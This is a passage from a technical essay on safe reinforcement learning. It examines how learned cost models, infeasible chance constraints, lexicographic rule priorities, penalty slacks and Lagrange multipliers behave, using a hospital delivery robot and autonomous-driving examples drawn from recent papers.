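For example, suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 each and a tenth has a true cost of 150. The average is 24, which exceeds a limit of 20. The cost model scores the nine safe runs at −1 each and the unsafe one at +2. These scores rank the runs correctly and have the right signs, but they average −0.7, so the agent acts as if it has met the limit. Real costs are often skewed this way because one accident leads to others. A robot that hits an obstacle, for instance, is likely to incur more costs a moment later.

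The researchers tested this on the Safety Gymnasium tasks, where they knew the true costs. They trained agents on the true cost, a standard Bradley–Terry model, RLSF (a cost model that learns from short segments of behaviour), and their own model. The table gives the average true cost per episode after training, over five runs.

| Task | Limit | True cost | Bradley–Terry | RLSF | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
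| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

With the standard model, the agents went over the limit by 20% to 35%. They also earned slightly more reward than agents trained on the new model, so a team that compared only rewards and learned costs would have preferred them. RLSF made the limit too strict, and in Goal its agent earned a reward of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for the agent that knew the true cost. An error in a cost model can therefore make a limit either looser or stricter than the one the designer set.

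The new model adds what the researchers call a dead zone. Training pushes the learned cost of an unsafe run above a positive number, instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the distribution. They prove that this raises the learned costs of unsafe runs compared with standard training, but the higher costs aren't necessarily accurate. Of the dead zone sizes they tried for Goal and Push, 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small to help much and 2 made the agent overcautious.

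This moves the problem of choosing a number from the limit to the dead zone. Comparing the settings required the true costs, which the simulator supplied but a hospital wouldn't have. As a partial substitute, people can label a small batch of the agent's runs during training, and the algorithm adjusts the dead zone until the model predicts the same share of unsafe runs as the people found. A cost model that is accurate for old behaviour can be wrong about the behaviour a new policy discovers, and without any new labels during training, the agents again exceeded their limits, with costs of 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push.

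A simpler remedy is to give the standard model a stricter limit. Lowering the training target in Goal from 20 to 18, 15 or 10 reduced the true cost, but the agents earned less reward than those trained on the new model. Choosing the target also means knowing how far the cost model underestimates, which again requires true costs. If people have only labelled runs as safe or unsafe, there may be no explicit limit to lower.

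The same gap affects high-confidence safe RLHF, whose guarantee concerns the average score from its cost model. A larger test set makes the estimate of that score more precise, but it doesn't correct the score if the model underestimates harm. Li and colleagues also assume that people's judgments contain no mistakes or inconsistencies, and they list this as a limitation.

Capping the share of unsafe runs would avoid part of the difficulty. In the example with ten runs, the cost model underestimated the average but correctly labelled one run in ten as unsafe, so a 5% cap on violations would have caught the problem. The cap still depends on accurate labels. If a model misses a fifth of all collisions and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.001 corresponds to a true rate of 0.00125, and the hospital could tighten its cap to compensate. Training can make that correction too small, because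 it doesn't penalize the policy for the kinds of collision that the model misses, and the share missed may grow.

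## What a system does when the first priority cannot be met

A hospital can set a cap for good reasons and then find that its robot cannot meet it. If δ is 0.0000005, even Park is too risky, because its collision probability is twice the cap. The chance-constrained problem then has no solution, so the robot gets no instruction, not even to stay parked.

Slack avoids this by setting the limit relative to the safest available mode, so that mode always meets it. But a learning agent knows only the best value it has found, so it can satisfy the slack without being safe. In the Intersection experiment, the learners went on to earn reward while colliding about as often as a random agent. With an absolute cap, the hospital at least finds out that its equipment can't meet its standard.

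### Finding out that a cap is infeasible

With a single constraint, a designer can check feasibility by ignoring the reward and solving an ordinary MDP for the constrained quantity alone, as *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) points out. The robot's lowest attainable collision probability is 0.000001, so any cap below that is infeasible. With several constraints, checking them one at a time isn't enough. Park meets a cap of 0.000001 and Normal meets a minimum of 80 units of deliveries, but no mode does both.

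Feasibility can also depend on the state. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) considers a car whose brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. It can stop in time if an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, but if the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can prevent a collision by braking. A limit averaged over starting states hides this difference, because safe starts can offset those from which the car cannot stop in time.

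Constraints can be infeasible even when there is no emergency. *DRIVE* (2025) includes a case from recorded traffic in which a car spends an extended time less than 10 metres from the car in front. The planner requires a gap of at least 10 metres, so its optimisation problem has no solution. A planner that stopped computing at that point would leave a moving car without instructions.

### Minimising the violation first

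An obvious fallback is to get as close to the cap as possible. With δ = 0.0000005, this makes the robot park however valuable the delivery is, so swamping returns. In the crowded ward, under a cap of 0.001, the robot parks even though this only reduces its risk from 0.010002 to 0.010001.

The hospital could allow some slack in the fallback. With a slack of 0.0000015, the robot would drive in Slow mode whenever no mode met the cap. But suppose the cap is 0.0000015, so that only Park qualifies, and worn brakes then raise Park's risk to 0.0000016. No mode meets the cap any more, so the fallback allows risks up to 0.0000031, and the robot starts driving because parking has become more dangerous. Always using the looser of the two limits would remove the jump in allowed risk, but the robot would then exceed the cap by driving in Slow mode even with good brakes.

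The designer also has to decide what counts as getting close. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, works with rulebooks, which list rules, a measure of violation for each, and an order of priority that can leave some pairs of rules unranked. For each rule, the designer picks a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. A plan's score on the rule is

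max(ρ − γ, 0),

so plans within the threshold tie and the others rank by how far they exceed it.

In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on a pavement. Slowing down makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The violation is the square of the car's speed at impact.

| Plan | Chance of a collision | Violation if it happens | Expected violation |
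|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move one metre sideways | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cap of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed, since that plan breaks no other rule. With a stricter cap, it brakes or moves sideways, depending on how strict the lane-keeping rule is.

Suppose the car is too close to stop and oncoming traffic blocks the sideways move. Neither remaining plan meets a cap of 0.05%. If the fallback minimises the chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed. But a designer can write the same cap as a value-at-risk of at most 0, and the fallback then minimises value-at-risk. At the 0.05% level, value-at-risk is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing down, so the car slows and becomes ten times as likely to hit someone. Exactly the same plans meet both versions of the cap, so the two versions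 lead to different choices only when no plan meets it. Expected violation, which counts both frequency and severity, is lower if the car keeps its speed.

### Minimum-violation planning

A planner with many rules can minimise their violations in order of rank. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle that blocks a lane. A car can't get past without leaving its lane, so it has to give up either progress or lane-keeping. Of the five possible paths they compare, the worst hits the vehicle. Another makes the most progress but never returns to the lane. The best path makes slightly less progress but returns to the lane.

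The planner needs a number for each violation, so the researchers write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car eventually returns to its lane". This logic can measure how far and for how long a path breaks a rule. The usual way to optimise these numbers in order of priority is to solve one problem per rule, with each solution limiting the next. Halder and colleagues instead round each violation to one of a few levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule first.

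For example, let three rules have four levels each, from 0 to 3. A path with levels 0, 2 and 3 scores 0 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. A path with levels 1, 0 and 0 scores 16, so it loses despite doing better on both lower rules. An ordinary solver can then minimise this single score, which preserves the strict order for the rounded values.

Rounding also creates ties, which help prevent swamping. Halder and colleagues model the vehicle's motion as certain, but a designer could round probabilities in the same way, with one level for each power of ten. Park and Slow would both fall between one in a million and one in 100,000, so they would tie and the robot would drive in Slow mode. This would work even if neither mode met the hospital's cap. The weakness is that a small change in risk near a boundary can change the robot's choice. If better brakes cut Park's risk from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million,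 it would drop to a lower level than Slow's and the robot would park again.

Designers can also write exceptions in advance. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke in which a car may not cross a solid line, except to pass a stalled vehicle cautiously. This makes it possible to check afterwards whether a violation was justified. However, Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often impossible to list every combination of rules that might conflict, so they resolve conflicts while the car is planning.

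Other road users may be relaxing their own rules at the same time. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to plan for several vehicles that each have ranked objectives. A vehicle might, for example, speed only to avoid a collision. Each vehicle repeatedly computes its best response to the others' latest plans, and all of them replan after a few steps.

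### Which constraints to give up

When constraints have fixed targets, the system can meet some of them in full and abandon the rest. Tercan and Prabhu observe that the order of priority matters only if no policy can meet every constraint. The task is then to find the largest number k such that some policy meets the top k constraints together. The designer solves a constrained MDP with only the first constraint, then adds the next one and solves it again, until no policy meets all the constraints included.

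This means solving at most one constrained MDP per constraint. Adding a constraint never makes an infeasible problem feasible, so the designer can also start in the middle of the list and halve the range each time. With 15 constraints, the designer then solves four problems instead of up to 15.

Suppose the hospital wants a collision probability of at most 0.0000025, then at least 80 units of deliveries, then a trip of at most 20 minutes. Within the collision cap, the robot's best single mode is Slow, which delivers 60 units, short of the 80 required, so k is 1. Under thresholded lexicographic ordering, the robot then maximises deliveries within the cap. If one route delivers 60 units in 25 minutes and another delivers 59.9 units in 19 minutes, it takes the slower route and misses the time limit to deliver an extra 0.1 units. Deliveries now override the time limit, just as safety overrode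 deliveries before.

A method by Uchibe and Doya ignores the ranking of constraints. As Tercan and Prabhu describe it, the learner searches for an update that improves the reward without worsening any violated constraint. If no such update exists, it ignores the most violated constraints until it finds one. Tercan and Prabhu object that the ignored constraints may include the most important one.

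Which constraint the learner drops also depends on units. Suppose the robot has a collision probability of 0.01 against a limit of 0.001, and its vaccines are at 9°C against a limit of 8°C. In raw numbers, the temperature is over its limit by 1 and the collision probability by 0.009, so the learner drops the temperature constraint. If the designer divides each value by its limit, the collision probability is 10 times its limit and the temperature is 1.125 times its limit, so the learner drops the collision constraint instead.

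The algorithm in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) spreads the shortfall over the constraints. It alternates between a policy that is possible in the MDP and the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. If the constraints are infeasible, the two never coincide. The algorithm detects this and returns the policy that comes closest to satisfying the constraints, measured by how often it takes each action in each state. The designer can use the remaining gap to decide how to relax the constraints. The researchers say that few earlier studies deal with infeasible constrained MDPs.

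For example, suppose the robot must spend at least 70% of its time on deliveries and at least 50% on charging. The closest division is 60% for deliveries and 40% for charging, which misses each target by ten percentage points. A ranked rule that put charging first would meet the charging target by giving 50% to each. Spreading the shortfall is reasonable if the targets matter equally, but a hospital that ranked them would want the ranked rule.

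### Penalties in place of hard limits

Many vehicle controllers never face an empty feasible set because they turn their constraints into penalties. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, do this for nine groups of driving rules in four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Their controller uses model predictive control, which means that it plans three seconds ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second and plans again. Only physical limits, such as maximum braking, are hard. For each tier, the controller pays

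ρ × s²

at each step, where s is the amount by which the plan exceeds the tier's constraints and ρ is a weight. Control engineers call s a slack variable, although here it measures a violation and not a distance from the best attainable value. The weight for each tier is far larger than the weight for the tier below.

Hajieghrary and colleagues state that this only favours the higher tiers. A large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a safety violation, as in any weighted sum. Squaring the violation weakens the priority further. Suppose each metre by which the car cuts into its safety margin gains 10 units elsewhere, and the penalty weight ρ is 1,000. With a penalty of 1,000 × s, where s is the size of the cut in metres, the car would keep the whole margin because the penalty for each metre exceeds the gain. With 1,000 × s², the best choice is to cut the margin by 10 /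 (2 × 1,000) metres, or 5 millimetres, because the penalty for very small violations is almost zero. The researchers accept this because the squared penalty made their solver more reliable over more than 28,000 planning steps.

All the constraints in a tier also share one s at each step, which only has to be as large as the largest violation. The regulatory tier includes both the speed limit and the permitted distance from the route. As the equations are written, a car that has to go 2 metres too far from its route to avoid an obstacle can also exceed the speed limit by 2 metres per second at the same time without increasing the penalty. Giving each constraint its own variable would prevent this, but sharing one keeps the problem small enough to solve ten times a second.

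In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 0.04 percentage points lower than that of a replay of the human drivers. The losses were larger on some rules, including 2.3 points on the speed limit and 2.9 points on staying off surfaces where cars can't drive. The slowest plan took 104 milliseconds to compute, slightly longer than the 100 milliseconds between plans. The researchers call the controller a prototype and do not claim that it is formally safe.

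### Recovery steps and backup controllers

During training, an algorithm can respond to a violation by working only on safety for a while. Constrained policy optimisation makes small updates that are meant to satisfy the constraint. Ma and colleagues point out that algorithms of this kind need a hand-designed recovery mechanism for steps where no such update exists. A recovery step ignores the reward and reduces the violation. Another algorithm, CRPO, always works this way, improving the reward only when the constraints are met. If no policy can meet them, every CRPO step is a recovery step, and the delivery robot learns to stay parked.

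Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, apply a similar idea to each action. Let Ψ be the probability that the robot stays safe from now on, and 1 − α the target. The next action must change Ψ by at least

−F(Ψ − (1 − α))

on average, where F(p) is a concave function that is never greater than p. In the simplest case, F(p) = p. If the target is 99% and Ψ is 95%, the next action must then raise Ψ by four points on average. When Ψ is above the target, the robot may give up some safety to make progress. In two tasks with real robot arms, Chen and colleagues report a 30% higher success rate and 65% fewer safety violations.

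This kind of recovery works if the robot is at 95% because its policy is poor. If 95% is the best any policy could achieve from the current state, no action can raise it on average, so the requirement is infeasible too and the robot needs another fallback.

One option is to hand control to a backup policy that engineers have already verified. The learning algorithm of Liu and colleagues starts with a policy known to be safe and relies on it until a cautious estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. If Park is the safe policy and the limit is 0.0000025, the midpoint is 0.00000175. Past that point, at least one policy is sure to pass the algorithm's cautious test. If the limit is 0.0000005, there is no safe policy to start from, so the method doesn't apply.

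A backup also has to take over early enough. For the car at 20 metres per second, a backup that brakes as hard as possible can stop in time if it starts 40 metres from the obstacle, but not if it starts at 30. The main controller therefore has to give up control while the situation still looks safe, and the system must check at every step that the backup would still succeed from the next state.

Before deployment, a system can also decline to return a policy. The algorithm in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* returns "UNRESOLVED" if no policy passes its safety test, which is slightly stricter than the real cap. This prevents a hospital from installing an uncertified robot, but the hospital doesn't learn why the test failed. In the synthetic experiment, the cause was too few samples, but with a cap of 0.0000005, the delivery robot would fail the test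 with any amount of data. A robot already in a corridor can't just return "UNRESOLVED", because standing still also carries a risk.

### Multipliers that grow without limit

Algorithms that use a Lagrange multiplier have no built-in test for infeasibility. They raise the multiplier until the policy satisfies the constraint, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes for RCPO. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier keeps rising.

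With δ = 0.0000005, the robot starts to park once the multiplier λ passes 60 million per collision. Its collision probability is then 0.000001, still 0.0000005 over the cap, so each further update adds 0.0000005 times the learning rate to λ, indefinitely. If the algorithm divides the training signal by 1 + λ, as *Safe RLHF-V* does, the weight on the reward shrinks towards zero, and the robot ends up following the strict order even though nobody chose it.

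The multiplier can also stay too high after the problem is gone. Suppose the cap is 0.001 and the robot trains in the crowded ward for 1,000 updates. Even in Park, it exceeds the cap by about 0.009, so each update adds 0.009 times the learning rate. When the crowd leaves, each update can subtract at most 0.001 times the learning rate, because a collision probability can't be more than 0.001 below the cap. Undoing the increase takes at least 9,000 updates, and the robot may be needlessly cautious for much of that time. A tighter cap makes recovery slower because each update can subtract even less.

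Ma and colleagues use the multiplier's growth as a warning that the limit cannot be met. Instead of a single multiplier, they train a network that gives each state its own multiplier, λ(s). It should be zero where the policy is well within the limit, and positive and finite where the policy only just meets it. They prove that λ(s) goes to infinity in states where no policy can meet the limit. In those states, the algorithm learns the safest policy it can, while elsewhere it can still pursue the reward.

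In practice, the designer has to choose a threshold above which the multiplier is treated as infinite, but a large multiplier can also mean that the robot can meet the cap only by sacrificing a lot on lower priorities. With a cap of 0.0000015, the robot can meet the requirement by parking on half its trips and using Slow on the others. The multiplier is then 60 million, so a designer who set the threshold at 10 million would wrongly conclude that the cap was infeasible. The direct check, minimising the collision probability alone, doesn't have this problem.

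A designer could also stop the multiplier from rising above 10 million. Under the risk cap that no mode can meet, the robot would then settle on Slow, the best mode at that multiplier, and deliver 60 units per trip. The multiplier would no longer swamp the delivery reward, but the constraint would become a fixed penalty, so a valuable enough delivery could again justify any risk.

### After the budget is spent

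A chance constraint can also become impossible to satisfy during a run. Once an agent has exceeded its safety budget, the probability of a violation is 1 whatever it does next, so the constraint gives it no reason to avoid further harm. For example, if a hospital allows a robot to scrape one door frame and it has already scraped two, the constraint no longer discourages it from taking shortcuts that could scrape more.

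The same thing happens if an accident is certain but has not yet occurred. The car 30 metres from the obstacle will hit it whether or not it brakes. Braking would reduce its speed at impact from 20 to 10 metres per second, and the energy of the crash by three quarters. A cap on the probability of a collision does not distinguish between these two crashes, so if the lower objective is to save time, not braking scores better.

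To compare remedies, suppose the delivery robot has its first collision of the year with 10,000 trips left and must make all of them in the same mode. The yearly joint cap can no longer affect which mode it chooses.

| Rule for the remaining trips | Mode | Expected further collisions | Total delivery value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cap only | Fast | 100 | 1,100,000 |
| Total harm ranked above deliveries | Park | 0.01 | 0 |
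| The same, with a slack of one collision | Normal | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Penalty of 10,000 per collision | Normal | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| New 5% cap on any further collision | Slow | 0.02 | 600,000 |

Ranking total harm second, between the cap and deliveries, prevents the reckless driving but brings swamping back. Under this order, the robot would park from the first day of the year, because Park causes the least harm of the modes that meet the cap. Ranking total harm below deliveries would have almost no effect, since Fast and Normal don't tie on deliveries. The second-ranked objective therefore needs its own slack, and the hospital has to choose how much.

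Setting a new cap after a collision is simple, but it can reward the robot for colliding. In December, a robot that has used nearly all its yearly allowance has to drive very cautiously. If a minor collision would give it a new 5% allowance, it could deliver more by having one. Separate caps on having at least one, two and three collisions would avoid this, but the robot would have no reason for caution after the third. A limit on conditional value-at-risk keeps counting harm beyond the first violation, but the robot also needs a fallback for when it has already exceeded the limit.

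The penalty is the only remedy in the table that works the same way before and after a collision. Barrington's Filtered Maximization includes one, so if no option passes the filter, the robot can skip the filter and rely on the penalty. This requires the hospital to assign a number to how bad a collision is. To handle accidents that are already certain, the penalty should also grow with the severity of the accident. The car near the obstacle would then brake, and the car near the pedestrians would keep its speed, because slowing down there raises the expected harm.
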